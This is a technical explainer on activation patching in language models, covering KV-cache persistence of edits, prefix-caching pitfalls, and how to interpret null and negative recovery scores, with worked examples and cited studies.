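The patch after layer 2, the final layer, fully restores the output but has no further effect, even with a cache, because the model computes no keys or values after that layer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the general rule that an edit persists only if it can affect a key or value that later steps read.

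In a real model, the emitted token also carries part of the effect forward. If a patch turns "Rome" into "Paris", the next step begins from "Paris" in either mode. Separating the two routes requires a case in which the emitted token stays the same. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) reports one in Qwen3-4B. An edit in layer 29 before the answer left the first digit at 1 but changed 17 to 15, even though the hook was removed before the model produced the second digit.

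An edit's effect can persist in the cache by design or as an unwanted side effect. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes cached keys and values once, instead of using the usual method of editing hidden states throughout generation. *Improving Activation Steering* describes "KV-cache contamination", in which the cache keeps states that a steering vector has altered and the model reuses them in later turns of a conversation, which become less and less coherent.

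### Where a rhyme is held before the model writes it

A rhyming couplet is a good test of persistence because the model writes several words between receiving the information and using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let them write the second. In the donor run, the first line ended in "fear" instead. They overwrote the residual vector of the line's last word, or of the newline after it, one layer at a time, and counted how many continuations rhymed with the donor's word. Each figure comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline on average, so a patch that lasted a single step could have affected it only through the first word of the new line.

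In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word worked well in the early layers and much less well from around layer 30. Patching the newline became effective at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of continuations took the donor's rhyme. This figure is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts (the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer, and the models took the rhyme directly from the last word. Linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the hidden states) could still detect information about the rhyme at the newline in both models, but the models made little use of it.

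The final layer's output at an earlier position has no path to any later token. Ma and Rui describe the last-word patch as working at every layer in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which therefore can't be literally true. Either their sweep left out the final layer's output or the description is imprecise.

They also patched all layers at once at a given position:

| Model | Last word | Newline |
|---|---|---|
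| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The two prompts in a pair differ only in the last word of the line. If that word is a single token, overwriting its residual vector in every layer is nearly or exactly equivalent to swapping the prompt. The patched model should then rhyme with the donor's word about as often as it does when given the donor's prompt. If so, 85% for Gemma-3-27B is close to the maximum possible. The 1% for Qwen3-0.6B probably means that the smallest model can't rhyme, so it isn't evidence of where that model keeps the information.

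The two figures for Gemma-3-27B add up to more than 100% because the patches overlap. The newline comes after the last word and receives information from it, so patching the last word also changes the newline.

Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the transfer to the newline. Replacing the outputs of one, two or three of them had almost no effect, while replacing all five produced the donor's rhyme 46% of the time. A stricter test replaced the five heads' outputs with what they would have computed if only the last word had changed, and this produced the donor's rhyme 57% of the time. Extending this test to fifteen heads reduced the rate to 32%. So a larger patch can recover less than a smaller one when neither is a cut set.

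### Hooks, prefix caches and the decoding mode

The difference between the two drawings of the graph causes practical mistakes. In a cached generation loop such as the one in Hugging Face's documentation, a hook receives activations for only the newest token after the first call. Code that overwrites "position 12" will then raise an error or, if it first checks the length, do nothing. Code that overwrites "the last position" will change the last prompt token during prefill and then every new token, using the same donor vector each time. To edit an earlier position after prefill, the researcher has to edit the stored keys and values. The interpretability library TransformerLens keeps these in a list with one entry per layer, and each entry covers every position so far.

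Prefix caches, which let a program reuse the keys and values of an opening passage that several prompts share, create a less visible problem. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) points out that changing one token invalidates the cached entries of every later token. A patch does the same in the layers above it. An experimenter can safely reuse entries from before the patched position, but not from that position onwards.

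Serving software doesn't necessarily enforce this rule. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that this widely used program divides its cache into blocks and identifies each by its tokens, the block before it and a few extras, such as the hash of an image. None of these would record a patch. If ordinary blocks for the same text are already cached, the program will load them and skip those positions, so the hook never fires and the patch appears to have no effect. If the patched run goes first, the baseline run could load its altered blocks. vLLM lets a request carry a "salt", an extra value that restricts sharing to requests with the same salt. Using a new salt for every patched run, or turning prefix caching off, would stop the runs from sharing blocks.

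It is safest to use the decoding mode under study for the donor, recipient and patched runs. One reason is that numerical differences between decoding modes can change the generated text. In a test posted in the forum thread *KV Graft Steering*, a model generated 400 tokens from each of four random seeds. Two ways of supplying the same text through a cache produced identical tokens for every seed, but recomputing the full history at each step produced different text, starting between the 19th and the 135th token. Someone comparing a patched run that uses a cache with a baseline that doesn't could therefore mistake this divergence for an effect of the patch.

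Another reason is that hidden states differ between prefill and decoding. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DECODESHARE*, collected hidden states from cached decoding steps on a range of tasks and found a small set of directions along which the states varied in every task. When they removed these directions during decoding but not prefill, accuracy fell far more than when they removed other directions of equal number and strength. In one multiple-choice question, the model went from favouring the right answer by 1.08 to favouring a wrong one by 3.30. Removing directions estimated from prefill states at the last prompt position often did not cause the same damage.

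Shao and colleagues removed directions rather than copying values between runs, so their experiment doesn't directly test activation patching. But the hidden states at the end of prefill and three tokens into the answer have different inputs and different paths to the output, so a patch that fails at one may still work at the other.

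## What a null recovery shows

A recovery of exactly 0% is rare outside toy models. A researcher is more likely to measure something like 0.4%, with variation across prompts, and must decide whether that counts as null.

One way to decide whether a recovery is null is to choose, before the experiment, the smallest recovery that would matter, say 5%, and then check that the whole confidence interval lies between −5% and 5%. An average of 0.4% with an interval from −2% to 3% passes. The same average with an interval from −30% to 31% is inconclusive. An interval from 1% to 3% also passes, but it excludes zero, so "a small effect" describes it better than "no effect".

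Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, applied a rule of this kind to image classifiers that combine attention with recurrent layers. They replaced one block's output with its average and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from a shuffled perturbation of the same size. The average difference across the smallest model's blocks was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points, well inside their margin of 0.10. They found differences of up to 4.2 points in another classifier using the same test, so the test could detect an effect. However, the margin is fairly wide, because replacing a block lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average.

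A null recovery shows only that writing this donor value at this site in this recipient run did not change this measure by more than the margin. It doesn't show that the site is unused or that the cause is somewhere else.

### Noise and cancellation

A margin narrower than the noise is not useful. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the study of forbidden words, running the same prompt in a different batch changed next-token probabilities by a median of 0.003, but by 0.18 in the worst of 250 prompts. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) looked for interactions between attention heads in GPT-2 Small, and measured their noise by repeating every run in reverse order with a different batch size. All 281 measurements on heads from a known circuit exceeded ten times the noise, but only 111 of 268 on control heads did. Kadu and colleagues called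 the comparison with the controls unresolved, which is more accurate than treating the small values as zeros.

Recovery scores can also be compared with those from patches at random sites. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), a study of how language models learn causal direction, patched three random heads and found a recovery score of about 0.4 in absolute value. In that setting, a score of 0.3 from carefully chosen heads would be weak evidence that those heads matter.

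An average near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* patched vectors from a run without the instruction "Do not use the word…" into a run with it. At layer 26, this raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 on prompts where the model had obeyed and lowered it by 0.11 to 0.14 on prompts where it had disobeyed. The groups were equal in size, so pooling them would have given an average change of only about 0.06. Plotting the effect for each prompt or squaring the effects before averaging them reveals this kind of cancellation. Kousar and Zia took the second approach across blocks, after subtracting the part that noise would produce.

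The gap between donor and recipient can also cancel out when averaged. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows. In one task, the label was the square of the sum of 50 inputs. Corrupting 25 inputs with random values raised some predictions and lowered others, leaving an average gap of about 0.05. Shifting ten inputs in the same direction produced a gap of 1.81. Recovery is measured as a fraction of this gap, so a random error of 0.01 is 20% of the gap in the first case and 0.6% in the second. With the small gap, Gupta and colleagues saw large recoveries that changed with the random seed, which they discarded.

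### Patches that could not have worked

A null recovery sometimes means that the patch was never applied. According to PyTorch's *torch.compiler nn module* documentation, a compiled model by default doesn't detect changes to hooks made after compilation. A researcher who compiles the model before attaching the hook may therefore measure an unpatched model. A quick way to check is to write a large random vector through the same hook. If the site has a path to the output and the output stays exactly the same, the hook isn't working.

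The patching code in the first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells* reused a cache that earlier patches had modified, so each result depended partly on the patches before it. The corrected version runs a fresh pass for every patch.

Even with a working hook, a patch does nothing if the donor and recipient have the same value at the site. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes this precise in a simplified model where the effect of a patch depends on the difference between the donor's and recipient's values, while the effect of removing a component depends only on the recipient's value. Neither effect limits the size of the other. For example, patching a head that writes the same essential vector in both runs gives a null, even though removing that head ruins the output. Measuring the distance between the two values before patching can rule this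 out. If the distance is close to zero, the experiment needs a different donor.

The measure may also be saturated. Raw probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely change even when the logits shift.

A null recovery may also mean that the measure tracks the wrong answer. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. In one pair, the donor prompt contained 99 and 61 and the recipient prompt contained 12 and 61. After a patch along a single direction at the first number, the model answered 12. The patch had transferred the information that the first number was larger, but not the number itself. Counting how often the model answered "99" would have missed this effect and given a null result. Reading a few patched answers is enough to catch the error.

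### The cause arrives through other positions

*Semantic Gravity Wells* patched only the position where the model produces its answer. In layers 0 to 17 of 28, the patches changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01, whether or not the model had followed the instruction not to use it. That instruction was a few tokens earlier in the prompt, where attention in later layers could still read it. The null result therefore shows that the early residual vectors at the answer position don't carry the instruction's effect, though the vectors at the instruction's own tokens may well carry it.

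The natural test is to patch every position at one layer, which is a cut set and so must restore the output. This study can't do that directly, because its donor prompt has no instruction and so no matching tokens. A donor prompt that forbids a different word of the same token length would supply them, but the patch would then trace which word is forbidden rather than the effect of having an instruction. A researcher could instead keep the original prompts and block attention to the instruction from layer 18 upwards. If the model then behaved as though it had never seen the instruction, the information must have been arriving through those layers.

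### Another route is enough

The small chat model Qwen1.5-1.8B gives an example of redundancy. One prompt lists a man's four fruits as "Peach, Orange, Grape and Mango", then lists one peach, one orange and one grape and stops before the fourth fruit, so the answer is "Mango". The other prompt replaces "Orange" with "Mango" in the second list, so the answer is "Orange". The logit of "Mango" minus the logit of "Orange" is 9.35 for the first prompt and −10.72 for the second.

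Copying the attention output of layer 12 from the first run into the second recovered 79.9% of this gap. But removing the layer's attention from the first run left 92.6% of the model's preference for "Mango" intact, so removal alone would make the layer look dispensable.

The other route may be copying. The first prompt contains "Grape and Mango" and ends with "Grape and 1", so a model could get the answer by repeating whatever followed "Grape and" earlier. On the second prompt, this shortcut gives the wrong fruit, and removing layer 12 left the two answers nearly tied, with a logit difference of 0.08. That fits the shortcut explanation, although a single pair of prompts can't establish it.

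One way to test for redundancy is to remove the suspected alternative and then measure the site again. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, did this in GPT-2 Small with 1,000 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. One group of heads, the name movers, copies the right name to the output. Head 2 of layer 10 contributed 0.05 to the logit difference in the intact model, but 0.31 after the name movers were removed. The contributions of three other heads that earlier work had described as backups changed by at most 0.02. A small effect in the intact model is therefore not enough to identify a backup.

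Patching in both directions takes less work and often reveals that something is hidden. Restoring head 9 of layer 9, a name mover, in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting it in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the −2.281 discrepancy an interaction, because it measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

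Redundancy can also spread over many components. When Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type from a classifier, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone.

### Sites that matter only together

Suppose the output is the product of two internal values, a and b, both 1 in the donor run and 0 in the recipient run. Copying either value alone into the recipient run leaves the output at 0, a null recovery, even though copying both restores the donor output of 1.

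Vaidvanathan and colleagues found real heads that behave much like this. Some heads detect a repeated name, and restoring them one at a time in a prompt with three different names had almost no effect because there was no repetition for them to process. Corrupting the same heads in the clean run lowered the logit difference enough to place all nine among the 26 most important heads. In the fruit puzzle, heads 4 and 9 of layer 12 recovered 17.2% each alone and 74.8% together.

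Hindupur and colleagues built joint patches into their method. In the number task, head 14 of layer 14 copies information about the first number to the position of the second. They tested each head in that layer together with a patch on the layer-13 residual stream at the same position because, they explain, patching a single head into a corrupted stream has almost no effect. When the first number differed between the runs, patching one direction of head 14's output changed the answer in 46.0% of cases. Patching the direction for the second number never changed it, but patching both changed it in 67.5% of cases, so a direction that had no effect alone added 21.5 points. The scoring probably contributed to that null result, because it counts only complete changes of answer, not smaller shifts.

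In the same experiments, replacing the whole layer-13 vector at the first number's last token succeeded in only 7.2% of cases, while replacing it along one learned direction succeeded in 94.0%. Other parts of the donor's vector may have worked against the change, or the learned direction may act through a route that the model doesn't normally use, a danger that Makelov and colleagues described. Under either explanation, the null from the full-vector patch doesn't show that the site has no influence.

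The choice of measure can make a single site appear to have no effect, as happened with TabPFN. When Gupta and colleagues evaluated one row, patching the position of its label completely restored the prediction, and patching any of the other 264 positions had no noticeable effect. When they evaluated 64 rows at once, no position gave a valid recovery, and they concluded that the computation can't be localised by position under these conditions.

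A simpler explanation is that the patch may have changed only one of the 64 predictions being averaged. The 64-row input is 63 positions longer than the one-row input, which suggests that each row takes up one position. If so, patching one position can move the average by only about 1.6% of a typical row's gap. Gupta and colleagues also report that the gap was small in this setting. Scoring each row against a patch at its own position would show whether this explanation is right. The information was still in the model, because patching the full residual stream in the same task recovered about 100% at every layer.

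Kadu and colleagues calculated how much single patches can miss in an idealised case where sites affect each other linearly and the output is a cubic polynomial of their values. With two sites, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, but patching one site at a time can determine only 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five sites, it can determine only 16 of 56, leaving 71% undetermined. In the three language models they examined, single patches always gave some evidence about an interaction of this kind, but usually much weaker evidence than joint patches did.

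A direct test needs four runs:

interaction = Y(both patched) − Y(only A patched) − Y(only B patched) + Y(neither patched)

Here Y is the output measure, and the researcher holds the unpatched site at its original value so it can't respond to the other patch. The result is zero if the two effects add up, and 1 in the product example. For pairs of heads in the John-and-Mary circuit, Kadu and colleagues found a typical interaction of 2.6% of the second head's own effect, although the largest value for a pair was more often around 17%. So joint dependence is not the default explanation for a null, and four runs are enough to check for it.

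### Localisation by elimination

Researchers sometimes use a null recovery to locate a cause by elimination. If the cause must be in A or B, and patching A fails, they conclude that it is in B. Chodavarapu and Xu reason this way when they take failed patches on the residual stream as evidence for a cause in the cache. The argument needs four further premises.

A and B together must cover every place the information could be. If A is the residual vector at one position, B must include the residual vectors at all other positions, so "the information is in B" is a much weaker conclusion than "the information is in the cache".

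A researcher must be able to change one store of state without changing another. This is difficult for the residual stream and the key-value cache because the model computes each key and value from a residual vector, so a patch during prefill can change both.

The patch on A must be complete and last as long as the measurement. If a researcher patches one decoding step but averages the output difference over 100, even a perfect restoration of that step may give a measured recovery of about 1%.

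Finally, patching A must be able to produce an effect if A carries the cause. Redundancy, joint dependence and saturation can each make this premise false. The table shows why, using a case where A, B and the output are all 1 in the donor run and 0 in the recipient run.

| The output depends on | Donor's A written into the recipient | Recipient's A written into the donor |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | restores the output | destroys the output |
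| B alone | no change | no change |
| A and B together | no change | destroys the output |
| either A or B | restores the output | no change |

A failed restoration fits two of the four rows, so it doesn't show that the cause is in B. If the reverse patch also has no effect, only "B alone" remains. When A and B are exhaustive and separable, writing the recipient's A into the donor run creates the same state as writing the donor's B into the recipient run. The reverse patch on A therefore tests B directly, and a researcher who can run it doesn't need the argument by elimination.

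Null results can also mislead when the model is divided into more than two parts. If three sites determine the output by majority, patching any one of them alone gives a null in both directions, so ruling out each site that gives a null would wrongly rule out all three.

### Controls that make a null informative

Brain-stimulation research has the same difficulty. De Graaf and Sack (2018), in *When and How to Interpret Null Results in NIBS*, list three reasons to doubt a null: the stimulation may have missed its target, it may not have affected any neurons, or the experiment may have been too small. They recommend adding a condition where an effect is expected. In one of their examples, magnetic stimulation changed how people saw an ambiguous image when they tried to control what they saw, but not when they viewed it passively. The first result makes the second more credible because it shows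 that the stimulation worked.

For activation patching, a minimum set of controls would be:

1. Run the write-back and final-layer checks on the patching code.
2. Report the distance between the donor's and recipient's values at the site, and the size of the output gap.
3. Use the same hook, site and measure on a pair of prompts for which the patch should have an effect. The expected effect should be about as large as the one under investigation, since a strong effect can be visible to a measure that would miss a weak one.
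4. Give the confidence interval, the margin and the spread across prompts. Compare the result with patches at random sites.
5. Patch in both directions, and patch the site jointly with the most plausible alternatives.
6. Keep the patch in place for every step that the measure covers.
7. If the conclusion names another site as the cause, patch that site.

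## What a negative recovery shows

A recovery is negative when a patch moves the output further from the donor's. In Chodavarapu and Xu's experiment, patching all layers at once gave mean recoveries between −2.6% and −5.3% in three models. If the harm is larger than the noise, a negative recovery shows that the patch affected the output, which a null result doesn't. It doesn't show why the output got worse. The measure may have turned a trivial change into a large percentage. The donor's value may have combined badly with the recipient's values around it. Or the patch may have put the model into an internal state that it never reaches by itself.

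### Ratios without a floor

Recovery measured by KL divergence cannot exceed 100%, but it has no lower limit. A patch that adds 0.01 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms) gives a recovery of −100% if the divergence was 0.01 nats before the patch, but only −0.1% if it was 10 nats.

Because this scale is lopsided, random variation looks harmful on average. If a patch is equally likely to halve the divergence or double it, its recoveries are 50% and −100%, which average −25%. The logarithm of the ratio between the divergences with and without the patch doesn't have this bias, since halving and doubling cancel out.

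Averages over prompts also depend on the order of operations:

| | KL before | KL after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −100% |
| Prompt 2 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Mean of the two recoveries | | | −25% |
| Recovery of the mean divergence | 5.005 | 2.51 | 49.9% |

The patch removed half of the total divergence, yet the mean recovery is negative because of a prompt on which the two runs hardly differed. Computing recovery from the mean divergences instead weights each prompt by its divergence before the patch, so a single prompt with a large divergence can dominate the result. If divergence falls from 0.01 to 0 on nine prompts and rises from 10 to 11 on a tenth, the mean of the per-prompt recoveries is 89%, but the recovery computed from the mean divergences is −9%.

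Research on circuits offers real cases. A circuit is a subset of a model's connections that a researcher leaves running on the original prompt while filling all the others with values from a corrupted prompt. The usual score has the same form as recovery by logit difference, and researchers usually compute it once for a whole dataset. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) aims to explain single answers, so it needs a ratio for each question. It gives three examples from a multiple-choice test, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The middle columns show the probability of the correct option minus the average of the other three.

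| | Model, original question | Model, corrupted question | Circuit, original question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 215% |
| Question 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 132% |
| Question 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −157% |

On question 2, the model did better with the corrupted question, so the denominator is negative and a circuit that did worse than either run scores above 100%. Wu and Barez propose a replacement score between 0 and 1 that treats deviations in both directions alike. It gives questions 1 and 3 the same score of 0, although the circuit for question 1 missed the model's value by 0.14 and the circuit for question 3 missed it by 1.09. The bounded score is more stable, but it doesn't distinguish a small gap from a large error.

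In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced extreme scores to the ratio's denominator. They measured the ratio's distance from 1 on prompts that test subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. For one prompt, the distance was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 with a larger one. The worst scores came from prompts where the original and corrupted runs barely differed. The raw error tended to be larger on the prompts with good scores.

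The denominator explains only part of the result. Wu and colleagues also found that the effect is spread over more connections on prompts with a small gap, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of it. A bad ratio on such a prompt may therefore reflect a real shortfall, even though it exaggerates the size.

KL divergence can be infinite. Wu and colleagues saw this with Pythia-160M, where some probabilities were so small that they rounded to zero. Recovery is then undefined or minus infinity. Calculating with log-probabilities throughout avoids the problem. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Recovery computed from this divergence can still be very negative. If the starting divergence is 0.01, recovery could fall to −9,900%.

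Whether recovery is negative can also depend on how it is measured. Suppose the logit difference is −3 in the recipient run, 4 in the donor run and 12 after the patch. Recovery measured by logit difference is 214%. But the patch has moved the output from 7 points away from the donor's to 8, so recovery measured by distance to the donor is −14%. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores a circuit's performance separately from its distance to the full model, which would reveal such an overshoot.

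### When part of the cause scores below zero

Patching a value can give a negative recovery even when that value is part of the cause. Suppose the output is g times x, where g is in the cache and x is in the new token's residual vector. For instance, g might record whether an earlier "not" reversed the meaning of a sentence, and x might measure how strongly the current token favours an answer. The donor run has g = 1 and x = 1, so its output is 1. The recipient run has g = −1 and x = 0.2, so its output is −0.2, which leaves a gap of 1.2.

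| Values exchanged | Donor's values written into the recipient | Recipient's values written into the donor |
|---|---|---|
| x | −67% | 67% |
| g | 33% | 167% |
| both | 100% | 100% |

The last column gives how far the output moves from the donor's towards the recipient's, as a share of the gap between them. Writing the donor's x into the recipient run produces −1 × 1 = −1, which is further from the donor's output than the unpatched −0.2. This happens because the donor's x is stronger than the recipient's, and the recipient's g makes the stronger x move the output away from the donor's.

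Both x and the cached g matter, and the effect of each depends on the other. Patching g recovers just 33%, and putting the recipient's x into the donor run removes two thirds of the gap. The −67% alone therefore doesn't show that the cause lies in the cache and not in the residual stream.

Recovery can also be negative when the two values add rather than multiply. Suppose errors of +0.3 and −0.2 in two places add up to a logit error of 0.1. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error. Correcting the first error leaves −0.2, which quadruples the divergence and gives a recovery of −300%. Correcting the second leaves +0.3, for a recovery of −800%. Correcting both gives 100%. If two runs differ only by rounding, it is quite plausible that their errors partly cancel, and a patch that removes only some of them can increase the divergence.

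### Splitting the patching estimate

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive the general form of the dependence between g and x. They divide the model into a component M and its bypass B, which is everything that reaches later layers without passing through M. Every component of a transformer has a bypass, because the layer adds the component's output to a residual stream that already carries other information. Let Y(M, B) be the output, with 1 for a clean value and 0 for a corrupted one. Then:

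restoring effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

corrupting effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

interaction = corrupting effect − restoring effect

This is the same four-run formula that tests two sites for joint dependence, with the bypass as the second site. (The usual names in causal mediation analysis are the pure and the natural indirect effect.) The whole gap between the runs is the effect of restoring M alone, plus the effect of restoring B alone, plus their interaction. With x as the component M and g as its bypass B, the terms are −0.8, 0.4 and 1.6, which sum to 1.2.

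The size of the interaction depends on how far the two runs are apart and how curved the later computation is:

interaction = δ_M · H · δ_B

Here δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component and its bypass between the two runs, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the states between the four runs. For g times x, the second derivative is 1 and the changes are 0.8 and 2, which again gives 1.6.

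Vaidvanathan and colleagues expected similar prompts to produce little interaction. They ranked GPT-2 Small's attention heads by restoring effect and by corrupting effect, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.996 for a task in which the two prompts differ in whether one word is singular or plural, and 0.919 for the John-and-Mary task with the names swapped between the two prompts. It fell to 0.509 when the corrupted prompt had entirely different names, and to 0.15 for the same prompts in GPT-2 Medium. Similar prompts help less if the measure is KL divergence. For small differences, the total divergence shrinks about as fast as the interaction, so the interaction can remain a large share of it.

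Even the sign of a head's effect can depend on the rest of the model. Head 6 of layer 9 is a name mover, and its role in the task is well established. Restoring it in the corrupted run raised the logit difference in favour of the correct name by 1.085. Corrupting it in the clean run should have lowered the difference, but instead raised it by 0.473. This is a negative recovery because the patch moved the difference away from its value in the corrupted run, which was the donor.

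In another case, head 2 of layer 11 lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 when the three name movers were corrupted.

The same reversal occurs in groups of heads. Corrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads added 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit was intact. Once the circuit was corrupted, they pushed the output towards the wrong name, so corrupting them too raised the logit difference by 1.08. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of a joint patch is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more components. For 26 heads, that is about 67 million terms, so single-head scores don't reliably predict the effect of patching a group.

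These interactions are much larger than the typical 2.6% that Kadu and colleagues found for pairs of heads in the same circuit. The two results are compatible because a head can interact weakly with each of many others but strongly with all of them together. Kadu and colleagues fixed the outputs of two heads at a time, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared one head with everything that bypasses it.

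Vaidvanathan and colleagues considered three ways to get rid of the interaction, and each causes a new problem:

- **Ranking heads by restoring effect alone.** This drops eight of the nine heads that detect and track the repeated name from the top 26.
- **Using more similar prompts.** Swapping the names makes the interaction small, but all four heads of one important group then fall out of the top 26, including one that had ranked second.
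- **Replacing a value with its average over many prompts.** No single input produces the average, so the restoring effect and the interaction are undefined.

They recommend reporting the interaction as a finding about the model. This seems right for localisation, because a large interaction is a sign that the component's score holds only for the state in which the researcher measured it.

### States the model never reaches by itself

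The combination of g = −1 and x = 1 may never occur in an ordinary run. If so, the output of −1 shows how the model responds to an artificial state, and may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

Grant and colleagues first prove that patching single entries of a vector can easily move it outside the natural range. Suppose a model's two-entry vectors all lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. If the natural vectors fill a convex shape, patching always stays inside it only when the shape is a box aligned with the axes. They then tested three common methods on language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, rebuilding a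 vector with a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks vectors down into simpler features), and patching learned directions. In each case, the altered vectors were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural vectors were from each other.

An unnatural vector can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies a vector h by a matrix W, adding any v with Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. More generally, a change is harmless to claims about a model's output if adding it to every natural vector leaves the output the same. Such a change can still mislead someone studying the layers in between, but it cannot explain a negative recovery, which requires a change in output.

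Other unnatural vectors do change the output. In one of Grant and colleagues' constructed examples, the output is h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2, and h₁ always equals h₂ in natural runs, so the two cancel. The recipient's vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), with an output of 1, and the donor's is (3, 3, −1, −1), with an output of −1. They work out the patch on h₂, and the other rows follow from the same formula:

| Entries copied from the donor | Patched vector | Output | Recovery |
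|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | −100% |
| h₂ | (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 | 100% |
| h₁ and h₂ | (3, 3, 1, 1) | 1 | 0% |
| h₃ and h₄ | (1, 1, −1, −1) | −1 | 100% |

Only h₃ and h₄ cause the difference between the natural runs. The −100% for h₁ and the 100% for h₂ are equally misleading, since both patches break a balance that the model always keeps. Grant and colleagues think such an exact balance is unlikely in real models. The example still matters because a test for interaction would not detect the problem. The output is a plain sum, so h₁ and h₂ do not interact.

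In a second constructed example, an average-difference patch changes a small network's decision from class B to class A. For one of the two B inputs, the change depends entirely on a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. They report that the decision no longer changes if they move the patched vector to the nearest point between the natural A vectors, and they take this to confirm that the unnatural state was responsible.

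That inference is weaker than it looks, because the correction can't distinguish a hidden pathway from an ordinary one. The nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two natural A vectors, and the network doesn't classify it as A either. The other B input changed class through a unit that natural A inputs also use, and the correction would cancel that change too.

A patch can also cause what Grant and colleagues call dormant changes, which alter behaviour only in some contexts. In their extended example, the patched network chooses class A when a context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above 0.75. Normally, the value would have to exceed 1 to produce C. Testing the patch in only one context would miss this change.

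Their remedy, for methods that learn which direction to patch, is to add a training penalty for the distance between the patched vector and an average of natural vectors with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched vectors closer to the natural ones without lowering the patches' success rate. In a synthetic task, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the success rate was 99.7% before and 99.9% after. Across 30 training runs, patches that stayed closer to natural vectors also transferred better to new classes.

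The evidence is encouraging but narrow, and Grant and colleagues note that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The method also has nothing to adjust when a researcher copies a complete residual vector. The model produced that vector in the donor run, so it is natural by itself, but its combination with the recipient's cache or with the recipient's vectors at other positions may be unnatural. Grant and colleagues did not test such combinations, but their argument extends to them.

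### Telling the explanations apart

The easiest check is to print each prompt's divergence before and after the patch, along with the variation between repeated runs, beside the percentages. If the negative average comes from prompts with a tiny initial divergence, or if the increase in divergence is no larger than the variation between runs, the percentage is probably an artefact. Heimersheim and Nanda regard agreement between several measures as stronger evidence than any one of them, so a result that is negative by KL divergence but not by logit difference is a reason to examine the individual outputs.

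If the harm is real, patching in both directions shows whether the site also matters in the donor run. In the product example, patching x gives −67% in one direction and 67% in the other. The 133-point gap is the interaction as a share of the total difference, and patching g gives the same gap. A large gap means neither figure describes the site alone.

Joint patches help to find the other part. If patching x gives −67% and adding a particular cached value brings the recovery close to 100%, the mismatch between the two caused the negative recovery. The joint patch should be as small as possible, because patching a whole cut set restores the output whatever caused the negative result. A joint patch can also reduce recovery, as when further edits undo a successful edit of the recurrent state in Mamba-3.

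There is no good substitute for running the joint patch. Kadu and colleagues fitted a flexible formula to the results of single patches and used it to predict the interaction between two heads. Its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 logits for guessing zero.

Random patches of equal size test whether the donor's information contributes to the harm. The researcher measures the length of the difference between the donor's and recipient's vectors, then adds random vectors of that length to the recipient's vector at the same site. If these increase the divergence as much as the real patch does, the site is probably just sensitive to disturbance. If they do much less damage, something specific to the donor's vector is responsible. Random directions can be more unnatural than any donor vector, so it helps to repeat the test with vectors from unrelated prompts, scaled so that the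 change has the same length.

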